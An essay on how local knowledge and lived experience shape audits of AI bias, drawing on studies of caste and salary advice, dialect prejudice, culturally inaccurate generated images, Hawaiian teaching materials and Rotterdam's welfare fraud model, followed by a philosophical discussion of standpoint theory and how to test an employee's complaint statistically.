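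An imported list can leave out other divisions besides caste. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) uses 39,150 prompts in which an Indian technology worker or graduate asks what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make or what price to charge. The prompts contain 87 markers of identity, 24 of them for caste. Across nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, two prompts that differed only in the marker produced figures 20.2% apart on average, roughly the difference between 900,000 and 1.1 million rupees. The average gap ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. For most models the widest gaps were between urban and rural users, usually followed by gaps involving disability. An auditor who tested only for race, gender and caste would have missed both.

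The 20.2% counts every gap regardless of which group comes out ahead, so it does not measure how much any group loses. Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no consistent order) to 1 (the same order every time). No model averaged above 0.35. Some of the variation is therefore erratic, which is a fault in a model that gives salary advice, but a different fault from consistently recommending lower salaries for Dalits.

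The division that worries a community may be between languages rather than demographic groups. Audits of political bias on YouTube often test whether it favours Republicans or Democrats. In Kyrgyzstan, where Russian was compulsory in schools under Soviet rule, parents told researchers that YouTube was drawing their children away from the Kyrgyz language. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern with automated accounts that imitated children. Research assistants from a university in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. YouTube mostly recommended videos in languages other than Kyrgyz. An account that had just watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account.

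Escher and colleagues then repeated the audit in Algeria, a former French colony. The most frequent recommendations there were Quran recitations, not videos in French. The software worked just as well as it had in Kyrgyzstan, but the team could not interpret the result because they did not know what worried Algerian families.

### What signals identity

Once auditors have chosen the groups, they need a way to tell the system which group a person belongs to. The hiring audits described earlier used names. Names can work for caste too, but only if the auditor knows what they indicate. In much of north India, Sharma usually indicates a Brahmin family, while Kumar indicates little about caste. Vedula and colleagues mention Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Names also signal several things at once, and no name reliably indicates that someone is old or poor.

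Vedula and colleagues therefore used habits and appearance as signals. They collected 140 candidate signals from a database of common associations and asked people which group each one brought to mind. A hundred annotators from around the world judged most of the list. For caste, the researchers recruited ten people in India, since few others would recognise a janeu, a thread that some Hindu men wear across the chest. These annotators associated it with Brahmins. Only 60 signals produced enough agreement to keep. None of those were for race, since even blue eyes for white people fell short, so the researchers dropped race from the test.

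The choice of signal changed the results a great deal. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B declined to guess when the question mentioned a Muslim or a man named Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". When signals like this replaced explicit labels, the eight open models' rate of correct "unknown" answers fell from 87% to 27%. The rate was 93% or higher when the researchers substituted irrelevant details, such as owning a blue pen, so the extra sentences alone did not cause the drop. However, some signals convey more than group membership. For example, a model might reasonably consider the fact that someone "is homeless", which was one of the signals for poverty.

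Dialect can reveal a person's background even when the text contains no name. Linguists study reactions to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects, ideally from one speaker fluent in both, and describe the person they think is speaking. If the content and the voice stay the same, differences in the descriptions come from the dialect.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in 2024. They took tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and versions of them in standard American English, and had models complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say each one. The models linked the AAVE tweets to more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy", although nothing in the prompt mentioned race. Using larger models or training on human feedback didn't solve the problem and sometimes made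 it worse.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the AAVE versions as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive. The gap was larger when a model saw both versions together, and also when the prompt named the dialects. The second result contradicts Hofmann's team, who had found less bias when the prompt named the dialect. Additional training to score both versions equally reduced the bias on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it compared two. An auditor should therefore test a system in the format its users will use, because a hiring tool that ranks applicants against each other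 may be more biased than it appears in one-at-a-time tests.

Writing the pairs takes knowledge of the dialect. In AAVE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working at the moment. Translating it as "she is working" changes the meaning, so the test no longer isolates the dialect. For the tweets in these studies, crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the standard versions. Tone is even harder to match, because teasing between friends can look like rudeness to an outsider, and a group may have reclaimed a word that used to be an insult.

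*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a matched-guise test of housing decisions that covers two Nigerian varieties of English as well as two American ones. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions of 260 sentences, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked their meaning and authenticity. Such reviewers can correct a sentence that sounds wrong, but they are less likely to notice a common phrase that the model never produced. The paper acknowledges that its Nigerian sentences reflect what a model has learned about these varieties, so a test built on those sentences may miss how models treat people who speak this way.

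### What an output means to the people it depicts

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to explain the difference between thin and thick description. A thin description reports that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what he meant by it, such as sharing a secret, flirting or making fun of someone else's wink. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI-generated pictures. A thin evaluation covers what anyone can observe in the picture, and a thick one covers what the picture means to the people it depicts.

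The researchers worked with 37 people: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts about cultures they knew, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore, and commented individually on the resulting images. Then they met in four-hour workshops to discuss the images and try new prompts. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation. They used what participants said to identify five dimensions on which participants had judged the images.

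Incorrectness applies to things with one known form. Colombo has a single Lotus Tower, so anyone with a photograph can tell when the generator has drawn it wrongly. Missingness is the absence of things that people expect to see. Sri Lankan participants noticed that the pictures of their country had no railway stations, no post offices and, although Sri Lanka is an island, no beaches. Specificity is whether the details belong to the community itself or to a neighbouring or better-known one. A participant in India could tell from the style of some saris that they came from the north.

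A picture is coherent if the parts of the scene belong together and people behave as they would in real life. One picture showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, and a participant said nobody does that. Another showed women wearing jewellery at a press club in Pakistan, where a participant said women go to protest. Connotation is what a picture implies. Pakistani participants complained that every man in their pictures had a beard. Many Pakistani men have beards, but a set of pictures in which every man has one repeats a Western stereotype.

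An auditor needs the most local knowledge to judge coherence and connotation, and the least to judge incorrectness. In the boating picture, the boat, the water and the building could each be accurate and the combination still be wrong. Local knowledge also goes out of date. A participant from India said her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but she no longer saw women doing so even in the villages. Someone who had studied Punjabi culture from books or old photographs might well have approved the picture she rejected.

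The beards show how thick and thin evaluation can work together. Nobody could have found the problem in a single picture, because each bearded man was plausible. An auditor would have had no particular reason to count beards until the participants pointed out the problem. The auditor could then use software to count them in thousands of images, which would give a far better estimate than a workshop that looked at a few.

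A participant from Kashmir described a case where counting would mislead an auditor. Suppose a developer notices that pictures of Indian women rarely include Muslims and adjusts the generator to show more hijabs. An auditor who counts hijabs in those pictures would record an improvement. Then someone asks for ten pictures of Kashmiri women, and all ten show women in hijabs. Most people in Kashmir are Muslim, so what looks like diversity to an outsider is, in the participant's words, "the dominant culture where I come from". She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim.

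The auditor in this example makes two mistakes. The first is judging a picture of Kashmir against India's population, which a census table would be enough to correct. The second is identifying Muslim women by the hijab, so the auditor doesn't count those without one. Correcting this requires some knowledge of how Kashmiri women dress.

Local people also disagree about what a good picture would be. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant thought that women in traditional clothes represented the culture better than the small minority who dress differently. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern part of society. An auditor who had asked only one of them would have gotten a clear answer without learning that anyone disputed it.

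### Which history and whose authority

An AI output can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is accurate. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where state policy requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Most of the teachers already used AI for teaching, often to plan lessons.

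One of the researchers' examples was ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. According to the answer, Hawaiians welcomed Cook at first, tensions grew, and the visit ended tragically with his death in 1779. The answer left out that Cook had tried to kidnap Kalani'ōpu'u, the ruling chief of the island of Hawai'i, and that his crew had brought venereal diseases and tuberculosis that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. Someone who checked each sentence might find nothing to correct. Readers would notice the omissions only if they already knew the history, and the teachers worried that their pupils did not.

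Another example was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu. Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. If Kai picks k pineapples, then k + 2k + (2k + 4) = 28, so Kai picks 4.8 pineapples. Anyone who does the sum can see that this is a mistake. Some teachers also objected to the pineapples, because the fruit recalls the plantations and their part in the colonisation of Hawai'i. They suggested kalo (taro), which was closer to their pupils' lives. A maths teacher from elsewhere would probably have corrected the numbers without seeing any reason to change the fruit.

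Working in Hawai'i did not guarantee this knowledge. In one workshop, some teachers saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle. Participants in the same workshop had never heard of the 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not judge a generated picture of one. In another workshop, a Native Hawaiian teacher immediately rejected the picture and predicted that new arrivals from the mainland would use it without questioning it. An audit that recruited "teachers in Hawai'i" could therefore get quite different results depending on which teachers took part.

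Hawaiian stories and proverbs exist in several versions, and practitioners interpret them differently, so an auditor often cannot compare an output with one correct text. For some material, the teachers said that before trusting a source they look at the author's *kumu*, or teacher, and at who taught that *kumu*. They sketched a tool that would show this genealogy next to each source. An ordinary citation would not be enough, and neither would the fact that a source was in Hawaiian. Teachers described Hawaiian-language newspapers whose content they considered foreign to the culture, including one piece that condemned surfing.

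Nobody has built the tool yet, and many of the sources it would need are not online. It would also suit some claims better than others. A lineage of teachers can show that a version of a proverb has standing in a community, but an auditor would still need historical records to check how many people died of tuberculosis. An auditor therefore also has to know which kind of claim they are examining. In one lesson plan, ChatGPT mixed up two stories about the demigod Maui, one about finding the islands and the other about capturing the sun. This was a plain mistake, and the teacher caught it because they had read the stories with the class.

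An institution's history can matter as much as a people's. From 2018 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used software to predict which welfare recipients were likely to commit fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built it from records of past cases, using 315 variables, and the city investigated the roughly 10% of recipients with the highest scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and tested it on realistic profiles. Financially struggling mothers who were not Dutch scored among the highest risks, and their scores were higher still if they were young and spoke little Dutch.

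van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have foreseen this from the list of variables. Since the 1970s, Dutch governments had increasingly tied benefits to people's efforts to find work, and officials had come to suspect those who fell short. In the same decade, publicly funded research on families from Suriname and the Antilles linked Black family life and single motherhood to dependence on welfare. Later debates about integration cast migrants as passive and unemancipated. The software's variables included the recipient's sex, number of children, age at first childbirth, length of relationship and time under a requirement to learn Dutch. To someone who knows the history, they describe a familiar suspect. But the list had no variable for how much money a person had received or whether they were entitled to it.

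The argument has a practical advantage, because an auditor can read a list of variables before the system has scored anyone. But the city's figures give only each variable's importance, not whether it raises or lowers the score. Age was by far the most important variable, yet nobody could tell from that alone whether the software was more likely to flag the young or the old. The journalists had to run the model to find out. Van Schie and colleagues were also writing after those tests, when it was already known which group to look for. A stronger test would have historians predict the results for an untested system, and would count their false alarms as well as their successes.

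Some evidence from the time supports them. Before the Dutch police introduced their crime-prediction system nationally in 2017, they removed a variable for the share of residents with a non-Western migration background. So at least one Dutch institution had recognised a related danger before Rotterdam began using its system. The Rotterdam list also shows why removing the obvious variable may not be enough. In 2021, the city dropped sex and the language variables but kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth. Age at first childbirth is calculated from the mother's age, so it still singles out mothers.

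### How much of this fits in a checklist

A company that audits systems in fifty countries could realistically write some of this knowledge down once and hand it to its staff. Nair and colleagues took their identity markers from Indian law, official classifications and earlier test sets, and anyone can reuse the list. A photograph of the Lotus Tower would be enough to check a system's depiction of it for incorrectness. An auditor could also turn the Rotterdam case into a standing instruction to find out whom a welfare office has suspected in the past.

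But such a list mostly supplies questions, and auditors have to find the answers in each place. "Which religion is in the majority here?" is a good question in both Delhi and Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, but the answers differ. Escher and colleagues used a good question from Kyrgyzstan in Algeria and could not make sense of the answer.

Other knowledge is easy to write down only after something has gone wrong. "Nobody goes boating at a gurdwara" is a clear rule, but no Sikh would think to put it in a guide for auditors until an AI system had drawn boats there. The list of things people never do in a given place is endless, so a checklist of them has to grow from cases, as case law does, and it will always be weakest on mistakes that no system has made before.

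The way people compile a list can also leave out the knowledge it most needs. Vedula and colleagues kept a signal only if the annotators largely agreed on what it meant. This sensibly protects against one person's guesswork, but it also favours signals that everyone recognises. A hint of caste that only people from one district would pick up would be left out, even if a model had learned it from their writing.

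The hardest part is what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. Participants often struggled to explain to Qadri and colleagues why a picture was wrong. Three, two in India and one in Sri Lanka, said only that there was "a vibe". A Pakistani participant spoke of "an energy". Qadri and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot necessarily put such knowledge into a rubric.

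That may be too pessimistic, since something people can't explain on the spot may still be explainable. A researcher could change one detail of a picture at a time, such as the jewellery, the posture or the light, and see when the feeling goes away. Discussion also helped. A Sri Lankan participant said that each of them noticed different things in the same image, and that talking it over would give them all a keener eye the next time.

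An unexplained reaction may also be wrong. It might come from snobbery about villagers or from unfamiliarity with another part of the country. An auditor can partly check this by asking several people separately and seeing whether they object to the same pictures. If they do, the auditor has good reason to investigate further, even without a rule to cite. Requiring a developer to fix a picture would be harder, though, when nobody can say what needs to change.

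Local people also have to learn these things, and their knowledge has limits. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant from Skardu, in the north, described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, including egg-breaking contests. Another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. She and the others learned about it in a few minutes of conversation, as a visiting auditor could have.

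Outsiders can also learn a good deal through study. For an earlier set of discussions about AI-generated images, reported in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues accepted people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh through lived experience, their profession or academic work, but not those who had only visited as tourists. Of the 36 participants, 17 were academic researchers and nine worked in museums, the arts and similar fields. The study did not compare what these groups noticed, so it cannot show whether the scholars missed things that others saw.

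Zhao and colleagues propose a kind of apprenticeship. A teacher who is unsure about an output could search a shared collection of earlier reports, see how others judged similar cases, and pass difficult ones to someone more experienced. Newcomers would start with simple checks and take on more interpretive ones as they earned the community's trust. The collection would serve partly as a checklist, but it would keep the examples and disagreements that a list of rules leaves out. This is still only a design, so nobody knows how quickly newcomers would learn from it or how much of the experts' time it would take.

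The researchers originally planned a general-purpose auditing tool for teachers across Hawai'i. They dropped the idea after the workshops because they concluded that it would oversimplify knowledge that depends on local practice and relationships. Some teachers who taught in Hawaiian were also afraid to put their own materials online, where people hostile to Hawaiians might twist them. These teachers might be willing to explain a story to an auditor they had come to know, but not want it in a manual that anyone could download.

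## The argument that lived experience is evidence

Auditors who can't get this kind of knowledge from a manual can ask people who have it, but must then decide how far to trust the answers. Suppose a company uses an AI tool that turns managers' notes into performance reviews, and a Black employee complains that it keeps calling Black staff "articulate". Many Black Americans hear the word as a backhanded compliment because it suggests that the speaker expected worse. The auditor draws 10,000 reviews of Black employees and 10,000 of White employees from the vendor's records, then scores how positive each one is using software that counts "articulate" as praise. The scores show no difference between the groups.

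There are two arguments for taking the complaint seriously anyway. The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. People exposed to a harm learn what forms it takes.
2. This makes them better at recognising it in a system's outputs.
3. Outsiders lack this knowledge and cannot cheaply acquire it.
4. So audits without such people miss harms.

The argument from standing concerns who is entitled to judge:

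1. People who bear a harm have a claim to take part in judging it.
2. They have this claim whether or not they judge more accurately than others.
3. So an audit that excludes them wrongs them, even if its findings are correct.

Writers on AI often conflate expertise with standing. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, describe closeness to a harm as both a form of expertise and a source of standing. They apply both ideas to a series of meetings in which about 409 residents of Austin, Texas, discussed how the city should govern AI.

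The difference matters when an auditor chooses whom to involve. If an anthropologist could spot demeaning reviews as reliably as Black employees can, the auditor could hire the anthropologist instead under the argument from knowledge, but would still have to involve Black employees under the argument from standing. Experiments that compare how much harm different raters detect can strengthen or weaken only the first argument.

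### Knowing from a particular position

The philosophical case for treating lived experience as evidence starts from the claim that everyone knows the world from some position in it. Haraway (1988) explains this in *Situated Knowledges* by comparing kinds of vision. Insects' eyes, human eyes and spy satellites each pick up some things and miss others, and none gives a view from nowhere. She calls pretending to have such a view "the god trick".

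She calls relativism a god trick too, because people who treat all positions as equal avoid answering for their own. For her, being objective means being open about where one is looking from, so that other people can question what one claims to see.

The auditor's 20,000 scores are a partial view, because somebody decided to measure tone and somebody built software that treats "articulate" as praise. The employee's view is also partial, since she has read only her own reviews and the few colleagues have shown her. Haraway thinks people with less power often see better, partly because they know how powerful people overlook or deny things. But she warns against romanticising them. Their positions are not "innocent", she writes, and people can be wrong even about themselves. On her account, the auditor may question the complaint but must question the tone score just as hard.

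Standpoint theorists argue that people at the margins of a society can understand some things better than people at its centre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* explains that feminist philosophers and sociologists adapted this idea from the Marxist notion of the standpoint of the proletariat. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that researchers can achieve "strong objectivity" only if they start from the lives of marginalised people, and that those who only try to be neutral achieve a weak kind. She also argues, there and in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, that criticism of a discipline's standards has to start from outside because its members share its assumptions and have trouble seeing them. An auditor who followed Harding would have asked Black employees what bothered them about the reviews before deciding to score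 tone.

The philosopher of science Alison Wylie gives the most careful version of this argument. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), she says that any defensible standpoint theory must reject two ideas that critics often attribute to it. One is that a group such as women has a fixed nature that gives all its members the same way of knowing. The other is that belonging to an oppressed group automatically makes a person know more.

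She distinguishes social location from standpoint. Social location is a person's position in a society's power relations, and it affects what they are likely to experience. A standpoint is a critical awareness of how such positions affect what people know, and people have to work to achieve it. So being Black does not by itself qualify someone to audit performance reviews. An employee who has compared reviews with her colleagues and thought about why the word bothers them is closer to having a standpoint.

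Wylie's main example comes from a detective novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a Black domestic worker who fills in for a rich White family's regular help in North Carolina. The family assume she is stupid, so they talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She also learns from the messes she cleans up and the errands she runs. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who knows a great deal about local White families through the Black community. Blanche forms theories about her employers, checks them against what others tell her, and identifies a murderer before the authorities do.

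The novel shows how such an advantage could arise, but it is not evidence of how often people in Blanche's position are right, because Neely decided that she would be. Wylie describes a real case from archaeology, where researchers, mostly women, began asking neglected questions about gender in past societies once women made up more than 20% of new cohorts in the field. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. So for some of them, being a woman in a male-dominated field may have been enough to prompt new questions, without the critical awareness that a standpoint requires. But ideas about gender were also changing outside archaeology, and it is unclear from this example how much each influence contributed.

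Wylie also distinguishes neutral investigators from well-supported findings, since people call both "objective". Political commitment can lead investigators to check assumptions that neutral colleagues leave alone. A finding can fit the evidence with depth, meaning that it is faithful to rich local detail, or with breadth, meaning that it holds across many settings, and the two often conflict. The employee's complaint has depth, while the auditor's scores have breadth. The scores are the better evidence of whether reviews of Black and White staff are equally positive overall, but they are almost useless for finding out what a phrase implies to the person who receives it.

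### Whether anyone believes the complaint

Even if the employee is right, the auditor learns nothing from her unless they believe her enough to look into what she says. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. Fricker (2008) summarises two kinds in *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice*.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because of the colour of his skin. An auditor would commit it by dismissing the complaint as oversensitive after taking a similar one from a White manager seriously. Auditors may not notice themselves doing this, so an audit firm could run a paired-input test on its staff, giving them identical complaints under different names.

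Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when someone tries to make sense of an experience and society lacks the concepts for it, because people like them have had too little influence on the shared stock of ideas. Fricker's example is a gay man in a society that understands homosexuality only as perverse or shameful. He may be unable to explain his desires to others, and possibly to himself.

For the reviews, the company's complaint form might offer "offensive language", "factual error" and "unfair rating". A compliment that insults fits none of them. If the employee ticks "offensive language", an auditor who looks for the offending word will find praise and close the case. The employee may be able to say only that the review annoyed her. Her annoyance may still be informative. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppressed people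 have an advantage in their emotions as well as in their knowledge.

Under Fricker's remedies, a fair hearer raises the speaker's credibility to what it would have been without the prejudice, and allows that a confused account may come from missing concepts. The hearer can still doubt what the speaker says. An auditor who rejects the employee's complaint because of good contrary evidence does her no injustice in Fricker's sense.

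People may discount testimony because they prefer numbers, even when they have no prejudice against the speaker. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023, including researchers, developers and activists. Many saw ethics work as a chore, and some tried to raise its status by making it more like engineering. One engineer disliked the model card, the standard form his team used to document an AI model, because another person might answer its questions differently. His team was building software to fill in the form automatically. Widder fears that such efforts raise the status of ethics work by teaching people to expect numbers, which makes it harder for people with evidence from personal experience to be heard.

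One interviewee was the only woman of colour on a team working on virtual reality, and the system showed her white hands in place of her own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that people with one hand could use. She cited research on the business benefits of diversity and then described her own experience, though she worried that colleagues would treat her view as a quirk of her identity. She was told that nobody had asked for these options, and every user ended up with grey hands.

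An auditor who compared users by race would give the grey hands a perfect score, because everyone gets the same ones. The interviewee disliked them and called the result "colorblind". She wanted to see hands like her own, so her complaint was not about unequal treatment, and a comparison between groups could not have confirmed it.

The episode is weaker evidence that people discount testimony in favor of numbers, because the published research she cited also failed and the reason she was given was commercial. Another interview supports Widder's argument better. A man who made deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) wanted an "objective" debate about them. He accepted that about 90% were pornographic, but played this down partly because no one knew how many users were making them. He treated a missing statistic as a reason to doubt a harm that the women in those videos could have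 described to him.

Widder chose his interviewees for the range of their experience, so the interviews cannot show how common such reactions are. They also do not measure whether, as he claims, numbers reduce the legitimacy of lived experience as much as they increase that of AI ethics. Numbers can also help people who complain. Widder notes that a witness cited Gender Shades, the audit of face-labelling systems, in testimony to the US Congress.

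He proposes "humble technical practices", in which researchers still count but say what their numbers cannot show and direct readers to people who know about it in other ways. An audit report on the reviews could state that the software scored tone, that it counted "articulate" as praise, and that a Black employee objected to the word. An executive reading it would know that equal tone scores do not answer the complaint.

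### How far the argument from knowledge holds

The first premise is about people exposed to a harm, but auditors usually recruit by group membership. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a philosophy blog post about how to investigate oppression, treats membership as a stand-in for three things that may give people better knowledge: relevant experience, an incentive to understand it, and contact with others who have had it. If an auditor knows only that one possible informant is Black and another is White, the Black informant is probably the better source on racism. An auditor who also knows what each has experienced should give that more weight than their race.

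Members of a group can also absorb prejudice against it, which philosophers call internalised oppression. Critics of standpoint theory therefore ask how oppressed people can reliably judge their own oppression. Dular and Ward give three replies in *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*. First, some people internalising prejudice does not show that many do, and critics rarely offer evidence of how common it is. Second, people outside the group are more likely to hold the prejudice. Some women believe that a woman's worth lies in her looks, for example, but many more men do. Third, people who seem to accept a prejudice may have practical reasons for acting that way. For example, a woman may give up her job to look after the children because men earn more.

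Dular and Ward also argue that the objection does harm, for instance by undermining oppressed people's trust in their own judgement. That is a reason to raise the objection carefully, but it does not show that the objection is false. Their other replies are good reasons to ask members of a group before asking outsiders. Those replies are less helpful to an auditor assessing a single complaint, because even a rare error might have occurred in that case.

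The objection that people internalise prejudice mainly gives auditors a reason to distrust a lack of complaints. Someone who has come to believe that "articulate" is high praise for a Black person will probably not complain when a system uses the word that way. Internalised prejudice can occasionally produce a mistaken complaint too. A speaker of African American Vernacular English might object whenever a system uses the dialect, because her teachers taught her to be ashamed of it.

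A complaint can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. The employee is making at least two claims, one about what the word implies and one about how often the tool uses it for Black staff. She is well placed to judge the first but may misjudge the second. Because she knows the word's history, she may notice it every time it appears in a Black colleague's review and pass over it in a White colleague's. She has also seen very few reviews of either kind. In a reply to a reader's comment, a co-author of the Cardiff University post makes the related point that when a wrong consists of treating one group as inferior to another, one person's experience may not reveal the comparison.

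Experience of a harm is an even poorer guide to its causes. Wylie takes this point from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who observes that oppression often deprives people of the education they would need to analyse it. In Wylie's example, workers in a Mexican factory know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them but may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Similarly, the employee may be right about the word but not know whether it comes from the model, the company's instructions to it or the managers' notes. The auditor needs access to the system to find out.

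The third premise, that outsiders cannot easily acquire the knowledge, is often false for single facts, such as what "articulate" implies. Outsiders can also learn to notice other such words before anyone complains about them, but this takes much longer. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that standpoint theorists have to accept that men can achieve feminist standpoints and White people can achieve Black feminist ones. If so, auditors cannot treat their own race or sex as a permanent excuse for ignorance. For a particular audit, though, asking several Black employees to read a hundred reviews each will usually be quicker than waiting for the auditor to learn to recognize the problem as well as they do.

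An auditor who accepted whatever members of the group report would avoid all these difficulties, but would have no way to choose between two employees who report opposite things, or to find out that a complaint was mistaken. The main standpoint theorists do not ask for this kind of deference. The philosopher Milanovich describes the purpose of a standpoint as interpreting marginalised people's beliefs in light of the ideology that may have distorted them.

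A critic worries that requiring people to achieve a standpoint is elitist, and Milanovich defends the requirement. An auditor has reason to share the critic's worry, because it would be easy to credit complaints from employees who can talk about ideology and ignore those from employees who just say that the review was insulting. Wylie's discussion of archaeologists suggests that people can ask a good question without having a theory behind it.

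### Turning the complaint into a test

These objections are weaker if the auditor treats the employee's complaint as a hypothesis. Her experience is then a reason to test it before thousands of others, and the result does not depend on trusting her.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how the complaint and the sample fit together. Suppose that before the complaint the auditor thought there was a 10% chance that the tool used "articulate" more for Black staff, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the chance of getting such a complaint is 30% if the tool does this and 5% if it does not. Then

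odds after the complaint = 1/9 × 0.30/0.05 = 2/3

which is a probability of 40%. The figures are invented, but they show what prejudice would do. An auditor who assumes that Black employees would complain just as much about a faultless tool replaces 0.30/0.05 with 1, stays at 10%, and may never look any further.

The same calculation applies to the sample. The tone scores would probably have been equal whether or not the tool overused the word for Black staff, so the auditor's estimate should stay at about 40%. Suppose the auditor had instead run a test that detects the pattern 95% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it does not. A negative result would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.95 and reduce the probability to about 3%. A large sample therefore outweighs the complaint only if the auditor measured something that would have revealed the pattern.

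The obvious next step is to count the reviews that contain the word itself. Suppose it appears in 550 of the 10,000 reviews of Black employees and 510 of the 10,000 reviews of White employees. Chance could easily produce this gap of 0.4 percentage points. The auditor then asks the employee where she has seen the word, and she says it appears in reviews of people who answer customers' calls.

| | Black employees | White employees |
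|---|---|---|
| Call handlers | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 490 of 9,800 (5%) |
| Total | 550 of 10,000 (5.5%) | 510 of 10,000 (5.1%) |

Among call handlers, the tool uses the word three times as often for Black staff, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The gap had been hard to see when these reviews were combined with the 19,600 others. If these were the true rates, an auditor who compared only the totals in a sample of this size would get a statistically significant result about a quarter of the time.

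An auditor who searched every job title for a gap would eventually find one by chance. The employee reduced that risk by naming the job before anyone had counted. But the sample may include her own reviews and those of her colleagues. If so, the auditor would partly be checking her claim against the experiences that led her to make it. A better test would record her prediction first, then check it against new reviews.

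Suppose the word appears in 20 of 200 new reviews for each group. Then the employee was probably wrong that the tool uses it more for Black call handlers, but she may still be right about what it implies. The same sentence can be ordinary praise for a White call handler and an insult to a Black one. Comparing frequencies would not reveal this, because the tool writes the same thing about both.

Her claim about meaning needs a different test. The auditor could give a set of reviews to Black employees who have not heard about the complaint. Some reviews would use "articulate" and others a neutral phrase such as "explains things clearly". The auditor would then ask each person separately what the manager seems to think of the employee being reviewed. If many of them object to the first version and few to the second, the auditor has good evidence that the word demeans people, even though the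 tool uses it equally often for everyone. If hardly anyone objects, the employee who complained may have had an unusual reaction, or she may know something about the workplace that the others do not, and the auditor would have to go back and ask her.

This approach disadvantages the people who complain, because the tool keeps producing reviews during testing and the auditor decides which complaints to test and what result would be enough. If the company treats employees only as a source of hypotheses, it can use what they know without giving them any say in what happens next.

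### What the argument from standing adds

People often have a say in decisions that others understand better. Surgeons usually know more than their patients about the risks of an operation, but patients decide whether to have it, partly because they have to live with the result. The employee is in a similar position, because the reviews go in her file and affect her pay and promotion.

Fricker's work supports only part of this argument. She explains why disbelieving people out of prejudice wrongs them. But an auditor who consults no one and relies on tone scores for everybody need not be prejudiced against anyone's word. To show that this auditor also wrongs the employee, one has to argue that she has a claim to be consulted because she bears the consequences.

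At its most modest, that claim would entitle her to have the auditor tell her what the software scored, let her object to that choice, and explain the conclusion. A stronger version would give Black employees a say in setting the standard, for example in whether the tool may use the word at all. The strongest would give them the final decision on whether the reviews are demeaning.

The case for treating lived experience as authoritative is strongest on questions of meaning. If most Black staff hear a word as an insult, and the company knows this and keeps using it, the company is insulting them whatever its managers intended. The staff's reaction is part of what makes the word an insult, as well as evidence that it is one. The case is weakest on questions of frequency. Being harmed by the word gives an employee no authority on whether it appeared in 20 reviews or 60, and an auditor can fully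 respect her standing while telling her that her count was wrong.

What the company would have to do also matters. Dropping "articulate" from performance reviews takes almost no effort, so the company could do it out of respect for the people who object, without waiting for proof. But if a hospital withdrew software that helps it find the sickest patients, and the complaint behind that decision turned out to be mistaken, some of the people the complaint was meant to protect might go without care. These people bear the risk whether the hospital wrongly keeps the software or wrongly withdraws it, so the argument from standing gives them a claim to be involved in the decision, but it does not require the hospital to act on the first complaint.

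A group's claim is also harder to honour than a patient's, because members of a group disagree, and an auditor may defer to a spokesperson few of them would have chosen.

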